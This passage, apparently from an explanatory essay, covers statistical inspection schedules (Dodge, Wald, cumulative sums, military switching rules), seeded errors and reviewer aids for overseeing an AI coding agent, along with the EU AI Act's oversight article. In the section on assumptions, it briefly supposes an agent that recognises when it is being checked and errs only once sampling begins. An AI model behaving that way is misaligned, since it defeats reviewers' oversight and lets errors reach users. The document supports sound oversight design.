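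Because of this peak, a reviewer can use the rule without knowing the error rate. She decides what share of errors she could tolerate in the accepted work and calculates the required streak from that. When f is one in ten, i has to be about 1.1 divided by the tolerable share, which is 55 for 2%, 110 for 1% and 1,100 for 0.1%. Checking less after a streak is therefore reasonable if the streak is long enough for the team's tolerance. A streak of 20 is long enough only if the team can tolerate errors in about 5% of the accepted work.

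A mediocre agent will eventually produce the streak by luck, and Dodge's limit allows for that. Yuri Belyaev proposed a stricter version in 1975, which Hryniewicz also describes. Instead of restarting the count after an error, the inspector adds i to the number of items she still had to check. If the fifth of 20 changes is wrong, she had 15 to go and now has 35. If an agent errs on more than one change in i, the number left to check grows faster than she can reduce it, and in the long run she reads everything the agent produces. With i = 20 and an error rate of 10%, only about two errors would ever get through, on average, however many changes the agent made. Whatever the agent's error rate, the long-run share of changes that are still wrong after review is at most about 2.6%, half of Dodge's limit.

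Other modifications make the rule more lenient. Inspectors found it disruptive to return to full checking after every error, so in 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed returning to it only if a second error turned up within the next k checks, with k usually equal to i. That gives less protection against a sudden decline, so a further version has the inspector examine the next four items as soon as she finds an error. There are also plans with several levels, in which a longer clean record lowers the fraction checked, for example from one in ten to one in a hundred. The risk grows quickly as the fraction falls, because a one-in-ten sample misses nine errors on average for every one it catches, and a one-in-a-hundred sample misses 99.

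### Wald's test counts the errors too

A streak rule ignores everything before the last error. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that uses the whole record and can stop after any output. The reviewer chooses an error rate she would accept and one she wouldn't, say 1% and 5%. She also chooses how often she is willing to reject a system with the first rate or accept one with the second, say 5% of the time for each.

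She then keeps a running score of how many times as likely the record is at a 1% error rate as at a 5% rate. A correct output is 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, times as likely at the 1% rate, so she multiplies the score by 1.042. An error is one-fifth as likely, so she divides the score by 5. She accepts the agent when the score reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and rejects it when the score falls to 1/19.

If there are no errors, the score passes 19 at the 72nd output. Each error cancels about 39 clean outputs, so she needs 111 clean outputs in total after one error and 150 after two. Rejection can come much sooner, with two errors in the first eight outputs or three in the first 48.

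The reviewer can look at the score after every output without weakening the test. An agent that errs 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of ever being accepted, and one that errs 10% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance. If the true rate is around 2.5%, the test could accept or reject the agent. A test with a fixed sample size would need 181 outputs to keep the risks of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an agent down to 5% each. Wald's sequential test needs about 107 on average if the agent's error rate is 1%, and about 64 if it is 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same risks needs fewer outputs on average at either of those two rates.

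The number of correct outputs in a row that a reviewer needs depends on the risk of a wrong decision they accept, as well as the error rates they are comparing. In the University of York's table, *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, 55 correct outputs in a row are enough to favor an error rate of 1% over 5% if the reviewer accepts a 10% risk of passing the worse agent.

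Wald's test settles the question once, but a reviewer also wants to know if the agent gets worse later. If she keeps adding to the same score, the agent's earlier good record can hide the decline. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, warned about this problem with a similar plan. After a long stretch with few defects, the running total can be so far from the threshold for full inspection that a great deal of bad material passes before anyone notices.

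The usual remedy is a *cumulative sum* that can't go below zero. The reviewer adds 39 points for each error she finds, subtracts one for each clean output she reads, and returns to full checking at 72 points. Because her total can't go below zero, two errors in a row are enough to reach 72. If 500 clean outputs could lower it to −500, the agent would have to make 15 errors in a row. Hryniewicz recommends that future standards use Wald's test to end the period of full checking and a cumulative sum to monitor the sampling afterwards.

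### Switching rules for batches

Many factories inspect finished batches instead of a continuous stream. The international standard for this, ISO 2859, belongs to the same family as the American military standard MIL-STD-105E, and both have an inspector switch between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* lists the military version:

| From | To | When |
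|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | The inspector accepts 10 batches in a row |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails |
| Normal | Tightened | Two of five consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened | Normal | The inspector accepts 5 batches in a row |
| Tightened | Inspection stops | Five batches in a row remain on tightened inspection |

A supplier earns reduced inspection slowly but loses it immediately. To see how much this protects a reviewer, suppose the reviewer reads five changes from each batch and accepts the batch if all five are right. (The standards have their own tables of sample sizes.) An agent that errs 10% of the time has a 0.5% chance that its first ten batches will all be accepted, and a 68% chance that at least two of its first five batches will be rejected. For an agent that errs 1% of the time, the chances are 61% and 2%.

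These rules have a middle level of checking for ordinary doubt, whereas Dodge's rule goes straight from a small sample to full checking. They also include a point at which inspection stops. Under Dodge's rule, an inspector could go on reading a hopeless agent's work forever, in effect doing the agent's quality control. MIL-STD-1235C, a later military standard for continuous production, prevents this by capping the number of items in a period of full checking. If the inspector reaches the cap, she suspends inspection and somebody has to fix the process.

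### What the plans assume

The calculations so far assume that the inspector catches every error she looks at, that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, say a process is in "statistical control" when it meets the last two conditions. An AI agent may not meet either of them, and a human reviewer will miss some errors.

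A reviewer who reads imperfectly misses errors and also mistakes some flawed runs for clean ones. If she catches 80% of the errors she reads, then under the i = 60 rule, 2.5% of the changes from the agent with a 10% error rate are errors that get through, compared with 0.16% with perfect reading. No schedule could prevent most of these, since 2% would get through even if she read every change.

Dodge's limit no longer holds when the error rate can change, but Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a weaker limit. In the worst case, the agent makes no mistakes while the reviewer reads every change, then gets every change wrong once she starts sampling. If she samples one change in ten (f = 1/10), nine errors would get through in each cycle of i + 10 changes, which is 30% of all changes for i = 20 and 13% for i = 60.

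Few agents would behave like that, and Hryniewicz reports that critics call the assumption hardly realistic. An agent that recognised when people were checking it would be an exception. A sudden decline is more plausible. If a model update raises the error rate to 20% while the reviewer is sampling one change in ten, she will find the first error after 50 changes on average, but she would need 149 changes to be 95% sure of finding one.

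Wald and Wolfowitz published inspection plans in 1945 that don't need a constant error rate. In a version that Girshick describes, the reviewer might divide 1,000 changes into 100 groups of ten and read one change from each group, chosen at random. As soon as she finds a second error, she reads all the changes in the groups she hasn't reached. On average, errors that get through can't exceed 1.8% of the changes, however the error rate varies. Dodge's rule with i = 60 gives the same limit but assumes a stable process.

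It does worse with bad agents, though, because the reviewer starts by sampling and lets errors through before she learns that the agent is bad. Those errors may also be concentrated in one stretch of work. Girshick reports that the US Census Bureau used a similar plan to control errors in coding and card punching, clerical work that is closer to an AI agent's output than telephone parts are.

Streak rules are least reliable when errors cluster. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an edition of the international standard, states that its plans assume errors occur randomly and independently. Suppose the agent's changes come in batches of five that are either all right or all wrong, and 10% of batches are wrong. A streak of 60 good changes is then only 12 good batches in a row. The agent will produce such a streak after about 127 changes on average, compared with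 5,555 if errors were independent.

### Adapting the plans to an AI agent

The reviewer can deal with clustering by counting tasks instead of changes. If the agent splits one task into five changes and gets them all right, the streak grows by one. She should also keep a separate count for each kind of work, and reset every count to zero when the agent gets a new model, new tools or new instructions.

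Sampling is the wrong way to check outputs where a single error is intolerable, however good the agent's record is, because a one-in-ten sample misses any particular error 90% of the time. If the agent proposes to delete customer data, for example, a person should read every such proposal.

Everywhere else, the random sample should never fall to zero, or the reviewer won't find the error that would send her back to full checking. Girshick notes that the sampling rate has little effect on the average quality of what gets through but a large effect on how much that quality varies, so a low rate may look fine for a long time and then let through a run of bad work. The selection must be random, because a reviewer who picks for herself may prefer short or familiar changes.

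There may also be a strategic reason for a minimum rate. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers as players in a repeated game. Developers can build a safe system or save money with an unsafe one. Users can adopt a system without checking it, refuse it, or check it, which lowers their payoff. One checking strategy is very close to Dodge's plan. The user checks every round until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time, and goes back to checking every round after catching bad behaviour.

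Players copy strategies that score well. When checking takes few points and developers build safe systems, users who never check score slightly better than those who do, so more users stop checking. Unsafe developers then do better, until users start checking again or give up on the technology. In one set of simulations, a user gains 4 points from a safe system in each round. If checking takes 0.5 points, the population cycles between good and bad periods. If it takes 1 point, developers end up building unsafe systems that nobody uses. Wide use of safe systems is stable when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the points a developer gives up for safety. In a version where players learn by trial and error, a minority of users who check is enough to keep most developers building safe systems when checking takes a moderate number of points.

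We can learn little about lucky runs from the model, because in it a developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and one check reveals which. The model is also theoretical, and its payoffs are invented. But the incentive carries over, because a vendor has less reason to spend money on quality if it knows that customers have stopped checking.

### Checking a long task part-way through

An inspection schedule can also cover the steps within one task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking a trip. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning to look for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

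The researchers modeled this pattern. In their model, each step has some probability of being right, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. A check takes time even if everything is fine, but the longer the user waits between checks, the more steps she has to search through after an error and the more the agent has to redo. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

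Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in three tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants did each task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, for which checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

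These savings are probably larger than a user would see in practice. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have none. The model also counts only time, and the researchers leave the harm from a wrong action, such as an email to the wrong person, to future work. They also assume that a user who checks will recognise an error, but in their first study people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

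Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the probabilities from benchmark results and then updating them with each success and failure, so that checks become rarer as the record improves. As described, this would let a lucky run relax the schedule, because the model uses only the average estimate. A 95% success rate has the same effect whether it rests on 20 clean steps or a record of 2,000. A cautious user could instead enter the lower end of a confidence sequence, and should count only the steps that somebody has checked.

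### A schedule for the coding agent

The reviewer from the earlier examples should write her schedule before the agent submits its first change. Suppose her team has made most changes easy to undo, so that a missed error takes up as much time as 50 reviews, or 12.5 hours. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 2%, which she sets as the highest rate of unread errors she will tolerate. With a one-in-ten sample, that requires a streak of 55. Because she catches only 80% of the errors she reads, she divides 55 by 0.8 and rounds up to 70.

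1. She reads every change that deletes data, alters the database or affects who can log in, whatever the agent's record.
2. For each other kind of work, she reads every change until 70 in a row are clean.
3. After that, a program picks one change in ten at random for her to read, once the agent has submitted it.
4. Any error in that kind of work, whether she finds it or a user reports it, takes her back to step 2.
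5. A new model, new tools or new instructions take her back to step 2 for every kind of work.
6. If she has read 300 changes of one kind without a streak of 70, the team stops giving the agent that work until someone has found the cause.

An agent with a 1% error rate would trigger the last rule at the start less than 1% of the time, one with a 5% rate about half the time, and one with a 10% rate 94% of the time.

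A second reviewer reads everything until she has seen 20 good changes in a row, then permanently switches to reading one in ten, even if she later finds errors. Allowing for the errors that reviewers miss, an agent that gets 10% of its changes wrong has a 19% chance of looking perfect to either reviewer over its first 20 changes, but only a 0.3% chance over its first 70. The table gives long-run averages per 1,000 routine changes for both reviewers and for a third who reads every change. It leaves out the 300-change rule and user reports, both of which would improve the schedule's results. Cost is the time spent on reviews and on repairing missed errors.

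| Agent's error rate | Relaxes after 20: read | Errors missed | Cost | Schedule: read | Errors missed | Cost | Reads everything: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 37 hours | 105 | 1 | 38 hours | 253 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 140 hours | 163 | 9 | 149 hours | 275 hours |
| 5% | 100 | 46 | 600 hours | 659 | 24 | 460 hours | 375 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 92 | 1,175 hours | 974 | 22 | 519 hours | 500 hours |

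The schedule takes a few hours more than relaxing after 20 correct outputs if the agent is good, but it saves hundreds of hours if the agent is bad. Most of the difference comes from going back to full reading after an error, which a reviewer who relaxes after 20 never does.

The start takes longer than these averages suggest. Seventy reviews take 17.5 hours, against 5 hours for 20, and she has to do them for each kind of work. An agent with a 1% error rate needs about 94 changes on average to produce the streak of 70. Once she is sampling, she'll find one of its errors about every 1,250 changes, and each time she has to start again. This gives her a reason not to record small mistakes, since each one means at least another 17.5 hours of reading. A team that worries about this could use Dodge and Torrey's version, in which the first error only puts the reviewer on alert.

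The table also shows that the schedule never takes the fewest hours when the error rate is known. At 5% she would do better to read everything, and at 1% to read nothing (a loss of 125 hours). Hryniewicz reports a general result that if the error rate is constant and costs are proportional, the best policy is to check either everything or nothing, and sampling can be optimal only when the rate varies around the break-even point. A reviewer who doesn't know the rate, or expects it to change, accepts the schedule's extra hours as protection against being wrong about it. The cheapest plans Hryniewicz found for quality that varies from one long stretch to the next had a very long initial streak followed by a very small sample.

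### Rules or discretion

An experienced reviewer may object that the schedule doesn't account for things she knows. It counts a spelling mistake in a comment and a security hole as one error each, and it gives a change that looks odd the same one-in-ten chance of review as any other. Skill can also make checking faster. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, two people who knew a cooking game well skipped most of the agent's steps and went straight to the ones that mattered.

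But people's sense of where to look isn't always reliable. Participants in the main study wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered easy, and many thought filling a shopping cart was trivial, although agents often failed at it. Discretion is also weakest after a run of correct outputs, which is when the schedule is needed. A reviewer who has just seen 20 good changes and may relax the checks whenever it seems reasonable will probably relax them.

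The reviewer can keep most of the benefit of her judgment if she may use it only to check more. If a change looks suspicious, she reads it, and any error she finds counts against the streak of 70. A clean result from an extra check doesn't extend the streak, because otherwise she could fill it with changes she already expected to be fine. If the schedule's numbers turn out to be wrong, the team can revise them on a date set in advance, so that a good week can't prompt the change.

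## Helping reviewers judge the record and stay attentive

The reviewer's schedule assumes that she catches 80% of the errors in the changes she reads. She can't check that figure against her own records, because an error she misses looks the same as a correct change. If she catches only 40%, she needs a streak of 138 rather than 70 before she relaxes. The schedule sets how many changes she opens, but not how carefully she reads them. Some aids could help her measure what she misses or judge the record, and others are meant to keep her attentive.

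### Planting errors to measure what she misses

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone places among the real outputs. Suppose a colleague seeds 20 errors into the changes a reviewer reads, and she catches 12. Her estimated detection rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

She can use this to correct the error rate she observes. In an earlier example, she examined 300 randomly chosen changes and found 18 real errors, or 6%. If she catches 60% of errors, the actual rate is 6% divided by 0.6, or 10%. The ends of the interval for her catch rate give 7% and 17%. Chance also affects how many real errors turn up in 300 changes, and allowing for both uncertainties gives a range of roughly 6% to 18%.

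The same correction applies to a clean run. After 20 changes with no errors found, the upper limit on the error rate is 14% for a reviewer who catches every error, 23% for one who catches 60% of them, and 39% for one who catches 36%.

She would need around 92 seeded errors to estimate her detection rate to within about 10 percentage points either way. If each error is in a separate change that takes fifteen minutes to review, she would spend 23 hours reviewing, compared with five hours for 20 errors. Someone also has to write the errors, keep a list of them, and make sure the ones she misses never reach users.

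All of this assumes that she catches seeded errors as often as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had seeded with errors. The experts caught 44% of the seeded errors overall, 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Suppose the colleague seeds only glaring errors and finds that the reviewer catches 55% of them, but she catches only 29% of the agent's real errors because most are subtle. She would then estimate the agent's error rate at 11% when it is 21%.

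Realistic errors are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI models as reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were too basic for the test to be useful. Better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The equivalent in code might be removing the line that checks whether a user is logged in, rather than adding a line that doesn't work.

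A team could also reuse the agent's own past mistakes. Its estimate of the detection rate will be too high if it uses only mistakes that reviewers caught, and too low if it uses only ones they missed.

A reviewer who disagrees with a seeded error but still approves the change has missed it for practical purposes, so that shouldn't count as a catch. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with planted errors but did little about them. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was a planted error and in 17% where it was correct.

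### What planted errors do to attention

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Screeners rarely see a real bomb, so a system called *threat image projection* inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of some passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of these images. They add that some of the images look artificial, which could make the system less effective.

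People miss rare things, and planting errors makes errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this helps. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, one in ten of which contained a T. In a second set of 250, they either mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T or added a block of 50 in the middle, half of which contained a T. After each extra display, the students saw the right answer. With either method, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

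The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and some saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this result, since students looked first at items that resembled the letter planted more often but didn't look at more items overall. If code reviewers behave similarly, a team that seeds only logic errors may get reviewers who are better at spotting logic errors but no better at spotting security holes.

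The effect was also modest given how many displays the experimenters planted. In the last experiment, detection rose from 69% to 74%. Feedback wasn't essential, at least for the letter that was planted often, so most of the benefit probably came from students expecting more targets. In the first experiment, the scattered extra displays raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. To raise the share of faulty changes from 1% to 25%, the reviewer's team would have to add 32 seeded changes to every 100 real ones, which would add eight hours of reading to every 25. A handful of seeded errors a month is enough for a rough measurement but may do little to keep her attentive.

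(If seeding does make her more attentive, the detection rate she measures will be higher than it was before the seeding began. She can't use it to reinterpret an old clean run.)

Becker and colleagues cite research at real airports by Catchpole and colleagues, in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt such a system may differ in other ways, and outsiders can't check much of this because data on screeners' performance are secret.

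The screeners' reaction is encouraging, because reviewers might be expected to resent being tricked with seeded errors. They would have better reason to resent managers using the results to rank them, since small samples can mislead. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors on average has a one in ten chance of catching 12 or fewer out of 20. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find. A team with only 20 seeded errors would do better to tell reviewers that the errors exist and use the result only to correct its estimate of the agent's error rate.

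### Showing how short the record is

People tend to judge a record by its proportion of successes and give too little weight to its length. A dashboard that shows only a percentage makes this mistake easy because it leaves out the length. It can instead show the count with the 95% upper limit on the error rate. The limits in this table assume that the reviewer misses no errors.

| Record | As a percentage | As a count with a limit |
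|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | 100% correct | 3 read, no errors found, error rate could be 63% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 100% correct | 20 read, no errors found, error rate could be 14% |
| 299 right out of 300 | 99.7% correct | 300 read, 1 error found, error rate could be 1.6% |

The longest record ranks last by percentage, although it is by far the best evidence. The count should include only outputs that someone examined, with a separate line for each kind of work and each version of the agent. This takes very little work if the team already logs what its reviewers read.

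Reviewers' own experience could weaken the effect of the display. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people revised a stated accuracy based on the accuracy they observed. A reviewer who reads "could be 14%" and then sees another ten good changes may give the number less weight each time. Even a full explanation doesn't always work, since some of the students in Singapore paid for predictions after a lucky streak although they knew that the predictions were random.

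Showing an upper limit on the error rate could also discourage people from using a good agent. After 20 clean outputs, the expected error rate under a uniform prior is only 4.5%, so a fair display might give both the upper limit and the expected rate.

A reviewer who knows how high the error rate could be still has to decide whether checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told an AI model how common errors were before it checked drafts of financial text for wrong figures. The model checked more as the error rate rose, and at 2% it checked nothing in three cases out of four. This isn't evidence about people, and whether the model's behavior was sensible depends on how much harm a missed error does. The reviewer's display could show the upper limit on the error rate next to the rate above which checking is worth her effort, for example "error rate could be 14%, checking is worthwhile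 above 2%".

### Letting reviewers see failures, and making them decide first

A short record often contains no errors, so many reviewers have never seen the system fail. Warning them is the easiest remedy, but Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Most AI products carry a general notice that the system can make mistakes. Trattner points out that such a notice doesn't give an error rate, and expects any effect to be small and to fade as users see correct answers.

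A team could therefore include some of the agent's real failures when it trains reviewers. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single early failure made students much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. The failures should cover every kind of work the agent does, because people who experience missed alarms become more careful about alarms but not about diagnoses. Reviewers may end up trusting the agent too little. Many of the insect experts who saw an AI's mistakes first never came to trust it, even though it improved. Trainers can reduce that risk by telling reviewers how many outputs they searched to find the failures.

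Another aid is meant to keep the AI's answer from shaping the reviewer's judgment. It requires her to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested prompts of this kind in 2021, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*, and according to Trattner, deciding first reduced overreliance.

Deciding first doesn't solve the problem, however. The doctors studied by Srinivasan and Thomason gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered every question before the AI argued with them, but an AI with a perfect record still persuaded two thirds of them to give up an answer they were sure of. Neither study had a group that didn't decide first, so deciding first may have helped, but people still accepted many wrong answers.

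Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation may not teach people much either. Trattner describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. People who saw an explanation without a recommendation did learn from it.

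Deciding first takes more work for some tasks than others. A doctor can name a likely diagnosis in a minute, but a code reviewer would have to write the change herself, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Before opening the change, she could do something smaller, such as listing the files it should touch.

### Pointing to the doubtful parts

A reviewer who can't read every change will want to read the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of the agent's next 1,000 changes are wrong, and the agent marks 200 of the 1,000 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she reads, she will catch 24 by reading the 200 marked changes, compared with about 8 by reading 200 at random.

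That calculation assumes that the marks are informative and that people use them to decide what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested what people do with such marks. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, which answered four of them correctly. Before deciding, they could follow links in the model's answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red.

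| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and there was no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. The scores for each step made people check outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. None of the cues improved accuracy, and the small differences in the last column could be due to chance.

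One likely reason is that the scores weren't very accurate. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores, because language models are often confident when they are wrong. They also computed and displayed the scores differently in each group, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or something else, such as the diagram, made the difference. Even so, a team that adds uncertainty cues to make its reviewers check more should measure whether the reviewers do check more.

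A reviewer who follows the marks should still read some unmarked changes at random. In the example above, 20 of the 50 errors are in the unmarked changes, and if she never reads any of those changes, her record will make them all look fine.

### Help that changes with the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct for trust directly. When a participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added an explanation supporting its next answer. When the rating was above 8, the AI added a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

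At moments of high trust, the counter-explanations led both doctors making diagnoses and other people answering science questions to accept fewer wrong answers. Showing them all the time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any. The researchers suspect that people stop reading them closely.

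These experiments used a simulated AI, but the researchers got similar results with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was high, people accepted 56% of its wrong answers without help and 42% with counter-explanations. When trust was low, the share of its correct answers that they rejected fell from 65% to 44% with help. The model is small and old, and each group had only 30 people.

A ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A pause can help someone who would otherwise accept an output too quickly, but it may not help her notice rare errors. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a forced delay did not eliminate the rare-target effect.

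Comparing only moments of high trust may mean comparing different kinds of people, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random, because the help itself can change who reaches a rating of 9. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be right when the AI is much better than the user.

A bigger practical problem is that the system has to estimate how much the user trusts it. Few reviewers would rate their trust after every change, so the researchers tried to infer it from the record. The AI's accuracy on the last five problems correlated at only 0.35 with people's reported trust, and the best of the five methods reached 0.51. None of them was good at identifying when trust was very high or very low. So even when people learn the right answer every time, a short recent record is a poor guide to how much a particular person trusts the AI. An inspection schedule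 avoids this problem because it depends only on the agent's results.

### Tasks that people can't complete by copying

Most of these aids let the reviewer skip the check. Trattner's theory starts from *check-requiring* tasks, which a person can't get right without examining the evidence themselves. A person can get a *copyable* task right by repeating the AI's answer, provided that answer is right.

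His example is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right response is to withhold judgment. If an AI has already said that the evidence is insufficient, a person can copy that answer. But suppose the person is asked which change to the trial would alter the right response: younger athletes, ten weeks instead of eight, a cycling test instead of a running test, or adults who don't exercise regularly. The AI's verdict doesn't answer this, so the person has to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim.

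A reviewer can approve code without checking it. A team could require her to check by asking which of four inputs the program will handle differently after the change. Someone, or another program, would have to write each question and know the answer, and the reviewer would spend time on questions about changes that were fine.

The theory is mainly about what people learn. It applies to practice in which people judge claims with an AI's help and then read a correct explanation from another source. Trattner assumes that they learn mostly from the checks they make themselves, whatever prompted them, and that with a copyable task they check less as the AI seems more reliable. He gives a formula for how reliable it seems:

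perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the weight the person gives the statement, measured in verdicts. Suppose someone hears that an AI is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, they would estimate its reliability at 28/30, or 93%. This is the same Beta calculation as before, with the statement as the imaginary earlier record, and it shows how a run of correct verdicts could weaken the effect of a warning.

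The theory predicts that when people can complete a task by copying the AI's answers, those who hear that the AI sometimes errs should check more than those who hear that it is always right. They should therefore be better at judging new claims on their own months later, even if they never see an error. This advantage should disappear when the task requires everyone to check. If doubt also makes people think harder while they check, some of the advantage should remain.

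Trattner collected no data, so these are predictions rather than findings. In his simulations, people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had heard that it erred, 57% when they had heard this and it did err, and 100% when the task required checking. The order of these figures follows from his assumptions, and their size depends on values he chose. Among his predictions about the direction of an effect, he calls the benefit of stating an error rate the riskiest, because warnings have protected people less than experience has. He estimates that a study would need about 530 people per group to show that the advantage has shrunk to less than 2 percentage points.

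The theory also doesn't cover everyday oversight in which nobody notices the AI's errors, the situation that worries the reviewer most. The narrower idea, that people will examine the work if they have to do so to answer, doesn't depend on the rest of the theory.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay alert to *automation bias*, the Act's term for the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override the output and stop the system.

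The article doesn't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

Warning people about a bias is a weak safeguard on its own. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, to let them experience failures, or to keep checking a minimum share of outputs. Its most specific requirement is that when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt.

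*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the providers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can describe the bias in a manual, but the organisation that uses the system decides how much time reviewers have for each output. Technical standards could make the duty more concrete, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
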